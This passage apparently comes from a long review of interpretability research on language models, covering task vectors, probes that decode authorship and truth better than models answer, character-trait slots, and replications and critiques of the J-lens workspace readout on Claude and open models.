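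Transfer can also fail to detect a task that the model spreads over several tokens or layers, because it moves one activation at a time. This may be why it worked poorly for the two exceptions, which involved counting colours or fruits in a list of three. With 32 examples, their task vectors recovered less than half the accuracy that the examples produced.

When a prompt called for several different subtasks in a row, the vector at the colon represented only the first. Representations of the later subtasks formed at the commas before their answers. This fits the idea that the model prepares each task when it is needed, but it differs from task-gated entry. A task vector for antonyms makes the model give antonyms without making it output the word "antonym". Li and colleagues compared different positions under one task, whereas the paired-question experiment compared different tasks at the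 same positions. The labels in that experiment also appeared on the passage's tokens, before the model began to answer.

### When the text comes before the question

A model may also encode a property of a text and still answer questions about that property badly. *Represented but misread* examines this in six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, the further training that turns a next-word predictor into an assistant. The main question was whether a human or an AI had written a given German chat message, newspaper segment or textbook summary.

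The study scores probes and answers on the same scale:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts this probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A negative d′ means that human texts tend to get higher "AI" scores than AI texts.

Probes at the last token of the prompt distinguished AI from human text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Even the lowest corresponds to ranking about 83% of pairs correctly. The models' answers were mostly near chance, and some were well below it. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so the human text got the higher "AI" score in about three-quarters of pairs. A general bias towards answering "human" can't explain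 this, because it would lower every text's "AI" score equally and leave the order unchanged.

The information in question was not sophisticated. Classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well as the probes.

Post-training lowered the d′ of the authorship answers by 0.34 on average, but it improved answers about negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes perfectly separated true from false negated statements in the original versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, but the models' answers had a d′ of only 0.80 and −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model imitates example conversations, these rose to 3.36 and 4.54, the highest value the test allowed.

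To find out whether post-training had changed what the models encoded or how they used it, the study trained probes on one version of a model and tested them on the other. For authorship, probes on the text's tokens lost at most 0.15 d′ on average at any depth. Probes at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, lost between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. This suggests that post-training left the encoding of the text largely unchanged and reorganised the representation at the position that produces the answer. The test had little power for the textbook summaries, because most probes scored so high that a loss might not show. Scores on the chat messages were low enough for a loss to be easier to detect, and the largest was 0.16.

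Exchanging activations between the original and fine-tuned models gave less consistent results. For authorship, the text's activations accounted for none of the change in OLMo 2, but in Apertus those in the lower layers accounted for part of it. For negated statements in OLMo 2, they accounted for most of it. Giving the original model the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement alone, at layer 12 of 32, produced 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encoded a negated statement, and the original model's upper layers could already use the new encoding.

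The study also steered the models by adding the direction that separates true from false statements to the last token's activation. This shifted the fine-tuned models' answers more than control directions did, but had no reliable effect on the original models. The result is consistent with fine-tuning having connected the answer to the encoded truth value, but it isn't independent evidence, because the direction at that position largely reflects the answer the model is about to give.

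The main authorship prompt puts the text before the question, so the question can't affect the text's activations. The experiment therefore can't show that a property enters those activations under one task but not another. The differences reported for the text's tokens are between two versions of a model, not between tasks.

The separation isn't perfect, because the introduction before the text already named the two options, human and AI. The standard prompt for negated statements even put the question before the statement. Putting the statement first made little difference to the fine-tuned models (d′ was 3.42 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus), so they didn't need the question while processing the statement.

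A training experiment showed that a model can learn to use information it already encodes. The study fine-tuned the original OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgments of news articles. On the newspaper segments, d′ was 2.18 after training with correct labels on those judgments and −0.06 with random labels. Probes on the text's tokens still transferred between the original and fine-tuned models with almost no loss.

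On the chat messages, the same training lowered d′ to −0.58. The features that distinguish AI-written from human-written news are apparently misleading for chat. A probe trained on the original model's representations to recognise AI-written news also tended to score human-written chat messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones, and its scores correlated at 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers.

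Unlike these comparisons, *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) varies the question while holding the model fixed, though it studies a different kind of information, the model's own earlier answer. The researchers added a fixed amount of a direction carrying the first answer and measured how far the answer to a second question moved. In 19 of 20 models, this sensitivity predicted how strongly the two answers were linked, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.95. How strongly the first question wrote to the direction predicted little. Giving the model a different persona could reverse the effect of the earlier answer on the next one. The influence of stored information can therefore depend more on the later question than on how strongly the model stored it.

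### One trait in two formats

In the list "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a model that has reached Bob's sentence may still carry information about Alice. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) examined how Qwen3-32B stores such information and which questions the model can answer with it.

They first gave the model 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. Every description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, without naming it. The researchers then trained a probe made up of several linear classifiers, which they call slots. At each position, the probe predicts the trait of every character described so far:

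p = softmax(Σₖ αₖ zₖ)

Here zₖ contains the k-th classifier's scores for the 15 traits. The weight αₖ determines how much that classifier counts for a given character at a given position, and the probe learns the weights along with the classifiers.

With one classifier, the probe was correct 29.7% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 47.0% with two classifiers and 56.3% with four. One classifier had specialised in the character whose description the model was reading, and another in the previous character. Their weights were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11). The model therefore encodes "the current character is patient" and "the previous character was patient" along different directions, so a probe built to detect one would largely fail to detect the other.

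The researchers then tested which answers depend on the information about the previous character. In short lists like the one above, they altered the information about Alice in Bob's tokens.

| Question | Effect of altering the information about Alice on Bob's tokens |
|---|---|
| Is any character tall? | almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | none |
| Who came after Alice? | the answer shifts towards a different character |
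| Do any neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | "yes" becomes more or less likely, depending on the change |

The first result is especially informative because a tall character anywhere in the list would justify a "yes". Altering Alice's own tokens did produce that answer. But when only Bob's tokens indicated that the previous character was tall, the model behaved as if no one was, even though a probe could have decoded the trait from those tokens.

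Bogdan and Lindsey cautiously compare this to blindsight, a condition in which people respond to things they say they can't see. The information about the previous character affected only the answers to questions that relate two characters. This pattern is the reverse of the one for the label "Spanish", which affected the answers to explicit questions.

The table doesn't fully isolate the effect of the question. The question about who came after Alice relies on her name, while the first two rely on a trait. The question about opposite traits also relies on a trait, but it appeared both before and after the list, so the model could prepare while reading. For that question, the researchers also added a direction to the activations, whereas in the other three experiments they replaced activations. A cleaner test would ask about opposite traits and about the presence of a trait after identical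 lists, with the same intervention for both.

The limitation affects models' behaviour. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the model has to link the word "food" to two people and two actions. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at answering questions about such sentences, and several larger open models often got them wrong too. Most models did almost perfectly when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually answered correctly even when the facts were combined, perhaps because they can use information about the previous character more flexibly, or because they spread the two facts over neighbouring tokens.

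### Directions that change meaning with the context

Researchers who use a probe assume that a direction represents the same thing in every prompt. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in Gemma 3 27B. Like the paired-question experiment, it varied the earlier text and measured activations on identical later text.

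The text was a yes-or-no question followed by either answer. The researchers trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers, using the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They summarised its performance as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)], where the sum runs over all questions q

φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the non-factual one. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the non-factual answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin, but it subtracts 3 if a conversation swaps the two scores.

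Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it two examples made the margin negative. This might only mean that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers retrained it with opposite-day prompts among the examples. The probe then had to find a direction that separated facts from falsehoods under either instruction.

The improved probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model's side of the dialogue contained claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually a claim to be a god. Afterwards, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, while its margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's accuracy followed a similar pattern, falling from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on the general ones.

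The researchers inserted this conversation as a script, so the model had not produced it. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model appeared to take a position. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the margin shifted back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play and doubt that the model's underlying knowledge changed. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

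In a related experiment, the researchers steered the model along a direction that made it more likely to answer "yes" in an empty prompt. The same intervention made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation, but "yes" more likely after a conversation about consciousness. A direction that keeps its effect in one new context may therefore not keep it in another. The researchers intervened before the answer but applied the main probe to the answer itself, so these results don't show whether the direction found by the main probe influenced what the model said.

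A much smaller change in the prompt, such as asking about a property, can alter how a model encodes that property. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes on Llama and Gemma 2 models, using statements presented alone and statements that followed an instruction to judge whether they were correct. Truth was decodable in both conditions, but the instruction significantly changed the direction the probes found. It could also improve how well a probe trained on one kind of factual statement worked on others.

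This possibility makes the results for tense and dialect harder to interpret. If a next-word question caused the model to encode "past" along a different direction, the J-lens could miss it, and the label would seem absent when only its encoding had changed. Training separate tense probes on the next-word question and the naming question would show whether the direction changes.

### Gating, format and readout

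The character lists provide the strongest evidence here for gating by task. Qwen3-32B uses its information about the previous character to answer some questions and not others, but the task gates only the use of this information, which is present either way. The task vectors show gating by position, because the usable form of a task appears where an answer is due. *Written Once, Read Differently* reports that the question can determine how much a stored answer matters. These studies support the general idea of task-dependent access, but they don't replicate the result for tense or dialect, because none of them shows the name of a text property entering the working representations under one question and staying out under another.

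Three of the studies show changes of format. Bogdan and Lindsey found one trait encoded along two directions, but the format changed with the move from one character to the next, before the question was asked. Poulis and colleagues provide the clearest case of a format that depends on the task, because their instruction asked for a judgment without supplying new facts. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found are harder to classify because the model's answers also reversed, so the conversation may have changed both what the model represented and how.

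In the authorship results of *Represented but misread*, the original and post-trained models both encoded enough information to separate the texts, but their answers didn't use it. The same was true for negated statements in the original versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. Better use of the encoded information doesn't fully explain OLMo 2's improvement, because fine-tuning also changed how the model encoded the statements.

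## Replications on open models and doubts about the readout

The J-lens works on any model with public weights, and several researchers have rebuilt it on open models. Most got sensible words from it, but some of the results on Claude reappeared only weakly or not at all. These problems matter for task-gated entry because half of the evidence for it is that "past" was missing from the top ten under the next-word question. If the lens sometimes misses labels that are present, we can't tell whether the task kept "past" out or the lens failed to detect it.

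### Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a J-lens for the 64-layer model Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted it on 25 texts of 128 tokens, while Gurnee and colleagues had used 1,000 texts. They left out the first four tokens of each text because those tokens have unusually large activations. Nanda writes in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that the core claims held, but individual results were mixed.

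| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the concept a model reports | weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | moderate success |
| Translation between languages | replicated, for both readouts and swaps |
| Typing errors | replicated |
| Associations | low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Two-step factual questions | swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate word |
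| Arithmetic | failed |
| Rhyme planning | failed |

The workspace layers also looked less uniform than in Claude, more like two or three overlapping bands than a single block. Nanda thinks the two failures could come from mistakes in the replication or from the model being weaker than Claude.

He counts the associations as a success despite the low scores, because the test accepted only one correct word per prompt. A readout full of apt words scored badly if it lacked the one the researchers had chosen. Counting only the word "past" could miss other apt words in the same way.

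Nanda concludes that the logit lens and the J-lens both work and that the J-lens is better. He notes that when Gurnee and colleagues built the J-lens from effects on a single token position, it was only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of its advantage comes from including later tokens. Including them should help with property labels, since a label such as "adjective" is seldom the next word of a story.

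In the replication, a property label also appeared in the readout without a question about that property. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, the readout contained Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean", and shortly afterwards "song" or "poem". When the researchers added text that made the context clear, the genre appeared earlier. Genre may therefore resemble a passage's language, whose name appears whether or not the task requires it. This result is preliminary, and Nanda's team found it by looking through readouts, not by comparing questions.

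### A failed test on GPT-2

An amateur replication on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, produced results unfavorable to the J-lens. It first measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction on 60 prompts not used in fitting. In GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, the logit lens gave that token a better median rank at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank was between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands in early layers and fell to about 5 to 38 only in the last two.

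The second measure used the tokens one to five places ahead, where the J-lens should have an advantage. At layer 9, the J-lens gave the correct tokens a log-probability 8 to 9 units lower than the logit lens did, making them several thousand times less likely. In GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the J-lens matched the logit lens at one of 23 layers and did worse at the others. The gap for later tokens was smaller than in GPT-2 small, but it grew from about 5 units at one token ahead to about 7 at five.

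Too little fitting data probably doesn't explain the J-lens's poor results in the replication. Increasing the data from 30 sequences to 150 changed almost nothing, and Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on ten texts was nearly as good as one fitted on 1,000. The choice of token positions mattered more. Leaving out the first 16 tokens of each sequence improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408, but the J-lens still did worse at every layer than the method it was compared with.

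The choice of metric explains more. Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens worse than the other lenses at predicting Claude's next token, so losing on next-token prediction doesn't show that it fails at its purpose. The result for later tokens is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens averages over effects on later positions. But that measure scores a lens on predicting the exact words that follow, and the model may never write an intermediate step such as "spider". Neither measure used prompts with a known intermediate step.

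GPT-2 is also favourable ground for the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues found that it works reasonably well there, unlike on some other models.

Model size probably matters as well. *JLence*, the reproduction on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, measured how often each lens's top word matched the word the model was about to output, which is close to the first GPT-2 measure. In the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the logit lens matched at least as often as the J-lens. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the J-lens matched 10.7% of the time at layer 19, against 2.7% for the logit lens. In Gemma-2-9b, the J-lens matched 11–14% of the time between layers 19 and 26, against 6–8% for the logit lens. These results fit the idea that the J-lens does better only in larger models, but they come from one pair of models in the same family and one model from another.

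The kind of prompt can matter as much as model size. *JLence* tested the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. The J-lens ranked "France" first at layer 6 and had "Paris" near the top between layers 7 and 13. The logit lens didn't find "Paris" until about layer 22. This is a single prompt, but it shows that the J-lens can give useful readouts of reasoning even on a model where it does no better at predicting ordinary text.

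### Common words and the top ten

A reader of the Anthropic study suggested that part of the J-lens's output reflects how common words are. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a constant vector, which gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty regardless of the text. In the GPT-2 replication, this bonus had a correlation of about 0.66 with the logarithm of a token's frequency. Removing it worsened the J-lens's rank at the first layer from 2,759 to 40,992 and the logit lens's from 43 to 910. Frequency had therefore improved both lenses' results, but it did not explain why the J-lens did worse, since the logit lens still ranked better everywhere.

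In the replication, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix made it win at 7 of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, the altered lens produced only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas. The score can mislead because common tokens often come next, so a lens can score well by ranking them high regardless of what the activation contains.

Qwen and Gemma models normalise without adding a constant vector, so this bonus doesn't arise in them. Token frequency could still affect the readout in another way. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's readouts favour English words over their equivalents in other languages. Nanda suggests that English tokens may just have slightly longer vectors in the unembedding matrix because they are more common. Their scores would then vary more, so they would reach the top ranks more often.

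A fixed bonus can't by itself produce a difference between two questions, because it is the same for both. But it makes the top-ten rule stricter for some labels than for others. "Adjective" is a rarer word than "past", so its absence under the next-word question is weaker evidence than the absence of "past" would be.

### No direct repeat, and the closest substitute

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the paired-question, imagine or character-counting experiments on an open model, although the tools are available. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, for example, includes ready-made lenses for Gemma 3 and for Qwen models with 4 to 122 billion parameters.

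In the nearest experiment, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) adapted the J-lens to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images as well as text. They took 100 photographs, each showing three objects, and wrote one question per object that identified it by colour, position or relation to something else, without naming it. At each layer, they read the activation just before the answer and checked whether the name of the requested object ranked above the other two. An image counted as a success only if this held for all three questions at the same layer. A readout that did not depend on the question would score zero, because the same object would rank first every time.

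Success was close to zero in the early layers and rose sharply in the workspace layers. When the researchers replaced the photograph with a plain grey image and asked the same questions, the scores rose much less, so the wording of the questions accounted for only part of the effect. The paired-question experiment lacks this control for priming.

One of their examples also counters the objection that a label appears only because the model is about to say it. The image showed a blue cup on the left and a yellow book on the right, and the questions asked only which object was on each side, so the answers didn't require a colour. Yet across much of the workspace band, "blue" ranked higher when the question was about the cup, and "yellow" ranked higher when it was about the book.

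These results support the general claim that a question can change which contents are readable. The researchers read only the position before the answer, so the results don't test whether a text property's label appears on the passage's own tokens. In the test on 100 photographs, the name that had to rank highest was also the answer to the question.

Huang and Wang's results also show that the top-ten rule can count a word that only the question could have suggested. In a question about a skateboarding move, "grind" ranked ninth when the model had a blank image and no text naming the move, and first when it had the photograph. A top-ten count would have recorded "grind" as present in both cases. The paired-question experiment needs a similar baseline, such as the naming question followed by a passage that gives no clue to the property.

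### How a missed label could look like gating

A missed label can look like task-gated entry only if the lens misses it under the next-word question but shows it under the naming question. This rules out some explanations, such as label names that span several tokens, which the J-lens tends to miss whatever the question. In the six comparisons on Claude, the labels appeared under the naming question, so the lens was able to display them.

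Tokenisation becomes a problem when researchers move to another model or another property. In Qwen3-VL, "bicycle" is one token after a space but two without it. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), a J-lens study on Qwen 3.6 27B and two Gemma 3 models, checked that every name it looked for was a single token in both vocabularies. Without this step, a repeat of the adjective test might fail to find the label under either question and wrongly suggest that the model never forms it.

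The phrase "what does this mean" shows up in Qwen only because its Chinese version is a single token. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar internal states that single-token vectors can't capture.

A more serious possibility is that another word carries the property. Huang and Wang gave their model a picture of the Canadian flag, asked which country it represented, and listed the ranks of related tokens:

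| Token | Rank |
|---|---|
| "Canada", with and without a leading space | 1 and 2 |
| "Canada" in Chinese | 3 |
| "canada", with a leading space | 4 |
| "Canadian", with and without a leading space | 7 and 8 |
| "canadian", with a leading space | 37 |
| "maple", with a leading space | 116 |

Variants of one name took six of the top ten places. A researcher who counted only the lowercase "canadian" would have recorded the concept as absent.

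The choice of word could also depend on the question. The naming question requires the word "past" in the answer, but under the next-word question the model might represent the same information through "earlier" or "ago". Counting only "past" would then make the information seem absent under the next-word question, when only the word had changed. The word can even be in a different language from the prompt. In Apolo's demonstration on Qwen2.5, "France" appeared when the question was in Russian.

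"Maple" ranked only 116th, but it had the third-largest weight, after "Canada" and "Canadian", when Huang and Wang rebuilt the activation from 25 J-lens vectors. A word can therefore contribute substantially to the J-space component even if it ranks far outside the top ten.

These extra words also affected the model's behaviour. Swapping only the "Canada" and "Australia" vectors changed the model's answer about the country, but it still gave Ottawa as the capital. Replacing the component along a larger set of directions changed the capital to Canberra. Across the flag images, five automatically chosen directions per country redirected nearly every answer about a capital. The broadest set of word forms redirected fewer than half, so a concept's name may be only a small part of what the model uses.

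### Labels that change from word to word

The J-lens may also detect some kinds of content more easily than others. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, analyse which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length one, they show that

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here, a is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final activations. The factors ρ_τ and ρ_c, which both lie between 0 and 1, measure how consistent the effect is across later token positions and across contexts, respectively. For example, a change that pushes the final activation by 1 at each of the next four positions has an average effect of 1, while pushes of 1, −1, 1 and −1 average to zero, although the effect at each position is just as large.

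The lens therefore favours content that stays steady, such as the topic of a document, over content that changes with every word, such as word type. Ostrow and colleagues suggest this is why concepts Claude was told to concentrate on showed up so clearly in its readouts.

The same preference could make a property look gated when it isn't. Under the naming question, the model may represent "adjective" steadily over several tokens because its answer will use that word, while under the next-word question it may represent the upcoming part of speech for only one token before replacing it. If the model used different directions for these two purposes, the J-lens could show the steady one and miss the brief one. This problem is less likely to affect tense, because tense usually stays the same throughout a passage.

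Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory only on an idealised statistical model and on small two-layer transformers with artificial data, so their results don't show how strongly the preference affects a label in Claude. But they also designed variants of the lens that pick up effects that alternate from token to token, which offer a way to find out. If "adjective" appeared with one of these variants under the next-word question, the ordinary J-lens would have missed it.

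Absence from the J-space can also depend on how researchers divide up the activations. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the J-space component in Llama-3.1-8B left the model's acceptance rate in a decision task almost unchanged, at 45% to 47%. Replacing the remainder lowered the rate to zero, which suggests that the relevant information lay entirely outside the J-space. But when the researchers divided the same activations with a sparse autoencoder, replacing the 25 most active features reduced the rate from 46.7% to 11.7%. The relevant information was therefore concentrated in a few components, though researchers could not name them with the J-lens.

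### Checks that would separate the two

Researchers could resolve several of these doubts by recording more from the runs they already do. For each label, they could fix a list of synonyms, spellings and translations before looking at any readout. They could then plot the rank and score of every word on the list at each layer and position, in place of a single count of top-ten appearances. The explanations predict different patterns under the next-word question:

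| Explanation | Score of "past" | Rank of "past" | Other words for the past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label stays out | much lower than under the naming question | far down | far down |
| The label narrowly misses the cut-off | slightly lower | just below ten | may also be close |
| Candidates for the next word outrank it | about the same | lower | ranks fall but scores do not |
| Another word carries the property | much lower | far down | at least one near the top |

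The word "past" is unlikely to have narrowly missed the cutoff, because it ranked far down in ordinary past-tense sentences. The published counts don't show whether the words for the other properties narrowly missed it, and none of the counts rules out that a synonym made the cutoff instead.

Longer word lists also create more opportunities for accidental matches. *J-Space* mentions ambiguous words as a weakness of the method, and "past" is one of them, since it is also a preposition in "walked past the shop". Matched control words help with this. If the passage is in the past tense, "present" is a good control, because it is also the name of a tense but the wrong one. Write s for a word's score, with N for the naming question and W for the next-word question:

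D = [s_N(past) − s_N(present)] − [s_W(past) − s_W(present)]

Suppose that "past" has a score of 2 under the next-word question and 6 under the naming question. If "present" rises from 1 to 5, D is (6 − 5) − (2 − 1) = 0, because the naming question raised both scores equally. If "present" stays at 1, D is (6 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 4, because the naming question raised only the score of the correct label. Fixed bonuses for common words cancel out of D. On present-tense passages, D should be negative, which would rule out that the naming question simply raises "past" more than "present" whatever the passage's tense.

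*JLence* shows why the control should come from the same category. In its 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, replacing "France" with "China" also changed the answer about Germany's capital to Beijing, with a probability of 0.72. The "France" vector apparently represented something closer to "European country" than to France specifically. A "past" vector might similarly represent tense in general.

Researchers also need to know whether the lens can detect a label while the model is choosing a next word. They could test this by telling the model that the passage is in the past tense and then asking it only to continue the passage. Since mentioning a concept is usually enough to bring it into the readout, "past" should appear on at least some of the passage's tokens. If it did, competition from next-word candidates would be a poor explanation for why it is missing without the hint.

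If the model encodes a label along a direction the J-lens can't read, the label's score would be low in all of these checks, so researchers need other instruments to detect it. *A Bag of Concepts?* used three versions of the lens, including the R-lens, on one of its Gemma models and compared J-space components with random subspaces of the same size. Agreement between lenses would make a missed label less likely, although lenses built from similar calculations may miss the same labels.

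New lenses need checking too, and a common way of comparing them, the cosine similarity of their raw vectors, is misleading. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* found a similarity of 0.509 between J-lens vectors from a fully trained model and those from a randomly initialised one. Much of each vector only reflects the residual stream carrying its contents forward unchanged, and subtracting this shared part reduced the similarity to 0.008.

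A failed repeat of the paired-question experiment on a small open model would be hard to interpret. When Huang and Wang followed a model through its training on images and text, concepts became readable early, but the question did not reliably determine which one ranked highest until later in training. A weaker model might show "past" under both questions because it has not learned to select the concept that the question calls for. *JLence* did not find a special role for the J-space in reasoning. In its 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing 40 fixed J-space directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, while removing random ones reduced it by 31.8%. Gurnee and colleagues removed whichever J-lens vectors were active at each token, so the difference between the two papers' results could come from the method as well as from the model's size.

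## Explanations of how a property's name gets in

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space. The same information can be inside or outside it depending on the task, so they suspect something like attentional selection is responsible.

Other explanations also fit the evidence. The model might work out the label from scratch when asked, or the label might compete with other content for limited room and usually lose. Training may also have taught the model to load some words while it reads and leave others out. More than one of these explanations could be true, since training could have produced a selection mechanism, but they predict different results in experiments that researchers could run with existing tools.

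### Selection

On the selection account, the model already encodes the property, but not its name, on the passage's tokens, and the question causes some part of the model to convert the property into a word. If the question is about tense, for example, attention can carry that request to the passage's tokens. A component that activates only when both the request and the passage's tense are present could then write "past".

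Gurnee and colleagues found components that combine two inputs in this way for other content. They used transcoders, networks that imitate a model's feedforward layers with units that are easier to interpret. One unit took as input the concept of water in several languages together with common French words, and its output was mainly "eau", French for water. They don't describe a unit that combines tense with a question about time, but such a unit could produce the pattern in the tense experiment.

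Later layers can also turn information outside the J-space into readable words. This is apparently why swapping the part of a country probe outside the J-space sometimes changed the model's answer. Selection requires a conversion like this, but the researchers didn't test whether the task controls it.

Other evidence concerns attention heads that carry J-space content between tokens. A head's query and key weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and its value and output weights determine what it copies from them. The researchers passed each word's J-lens vector through a head's value and output weights and measured how much the head amplified it. They also ranked the words' vectors by how closely they resembled the result. For "past", the head scored 1 if the vector for "past" ranked first and ⅓ if it ranked third. They compared the average score with the score for random directions,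 so a head that copied everything equally well got no credit.

The researchers use the term "broadcast heads" for the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers, judged on both measures. They set these heads' outputs to zero and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens words that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
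| Positions where the model's top next word changed | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an implanted concept (0.54 with all heads intact) | 0.09 | no decrease |

The broadcast heads clearly help to maintain the J-space's contents, and the model needs them to report an implanted concept. But this is evidence that the heads relay concepts, not that they select which ones enter. The researchers had added the concept's vector to the user's message themselves, so the heads only had to carry it to where the model answered.

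The model's weights provide another reason to keep the two apart. J-space directions connect strongly to the value and output weights of attention heads but less strongly to the query and key weights, so the signals that determine where a head attends are less likely to be readable as words. If a question selects a property by steering attention, the J-lens may show little of that steering.

To test for selection, researchers could record each head's output on the passage's tokens under the naming question and copy it into a run with the next-word question. If the outputs of a few heads were enough to make "past" appear, those heads would be part of the mechanism. Removing the broadcast heads under the naming question would test only whether the label reaches several tokens because heads copy it from one to the next.

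### Computation on demand

Selection assumes that the model already represents the property in some form that can be rewritten. However, a model could continue a past-tense story by following the earlier verb endings, and work out that the events are in the past only when asked. The mental arithmetic task is a clear case of computing something only when asked, because "nine" and "seven" were of no use for copying the sentence about the painting.

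The character count is a better candidate for selection, because Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps a running count to break lines even when no one asks for the number. Tense is harder to classify. Past-tense sentences changed a probe's output without any question about time, so the model encodes something about tense by default. But if the probe was responding to verb endings, the model might still have to infer when the events took place. For dialect, register and tone, Gurnee and colleagues report no probe that could show what the model encodes before it is asked to name them.

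The layer at which a label appears might offer a clue to how it gets there. In the problem "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the number 21 reached the top of Claude Opus 4.5's readout at about layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 came in the final layers. When the researchers altered the intermediate values one layer at a time, altering 21 changed the answer only around layer 71, and altering 42 only around layer 79. If the model computes a tense label in steps, words for the earlier steps might appear before "past" does.

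But the J-lens doesn't show every step. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the same problem, swapping "21" changed the answer, but swapping the words for 17 or 4 had essentially no effect. The model apparently did the first addition outside the J-space, and only the result entered it. "Past" could likewise be the result of a computation even if the J-lens shows none of the steps before it.

A better test would change the encoded tense without changing the words. Researchers could give the model the past-tense passage with the naming question and edit its activations in the layers before "past" appears, so that the tense probe gives a value typical of present-tense sentences. "Present" should then replace "past" if the model derives the label from what the probe detects, but "past" should remain if the model works out the tense again from the verbs.

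"Past" might also survive because the model has a second encoding of tense that the probe misses. To check, researchers could make the same change under the next-word question. If the model then switched to present-tense verbs, that would show that it uses the probe's direction, and the survival of "past" under the naming question would be good evidence of a separate computation.

### Competition for limited room

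The J-space holds little at a time, so a label might stay out because other content has taken its place. This displacement happened quickly in the word lists. When colours followed eight animals, a single colour was enough for colour words to dominate the readout and displace most of the animals. In lists of four 20-word categories, each category filled the readout during its own block and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. Within a block, words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so the change of category cleared them rather than distance alone.

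The experiment with two simultaneous tasks suggests that contents can also share limited space by appearing at different tokens. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the readout showed the citrus fruits the model was meant to think about, and at "on" it showed the answer to the arithmetic problem. When the model had two concepts to think about and no arithmetic, words for both appeared at "ook" and neither appeared at "on". Competition for space alone therefore doesn't easily explain why the labels for tense and part of speech were missing from the entire passage.

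In the experiment that blended the names of two countries, two readings of the same word competed. Gurnee and colleagues used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. An average over all trials could hide what happens in each one, so the researchers looked separately at the most ambiguous blends. By the middle of the model, the J-space component was close to one country in most trials, and which country varied from trial to trial. If the model had kept both readings, each activation would have been about halfway between the two countries. The rest of the activation was still near the halfway point in many trials and separated only in later layers.

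This order fits poorly with a simple version of selection, in which the J-space copies a decision the model has already made elsewhere. But the residual stream carries the blended input forward while later layers add to it, which may keep the rest of the activation near the halfway point for longer. So the J-space may only seem to settle first.

These three experiments used lists of animals and colours, concepts combined with arithmetic, and names of countries, rather than text properties. The results for text properties give little support to the competition explanation. "Spanish" appeared about as often when the model continued a passage as when it named the language, so predicting the next word doesn't push out every label. Number labels were also most common when the model had to give the first letter of the count, which takes one more step than giving the count itself.

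If competition for room explains the missing label, adding an unrelated arithmetic problem to the naming question should make "past" appear at fewer positions, and at fewer still as the problem gets harder. Under the next-word question, "past" should appear more often in passages that are easy to continue. If neither effect appeared, lack of room would be a poor explanation.

### What training contributes

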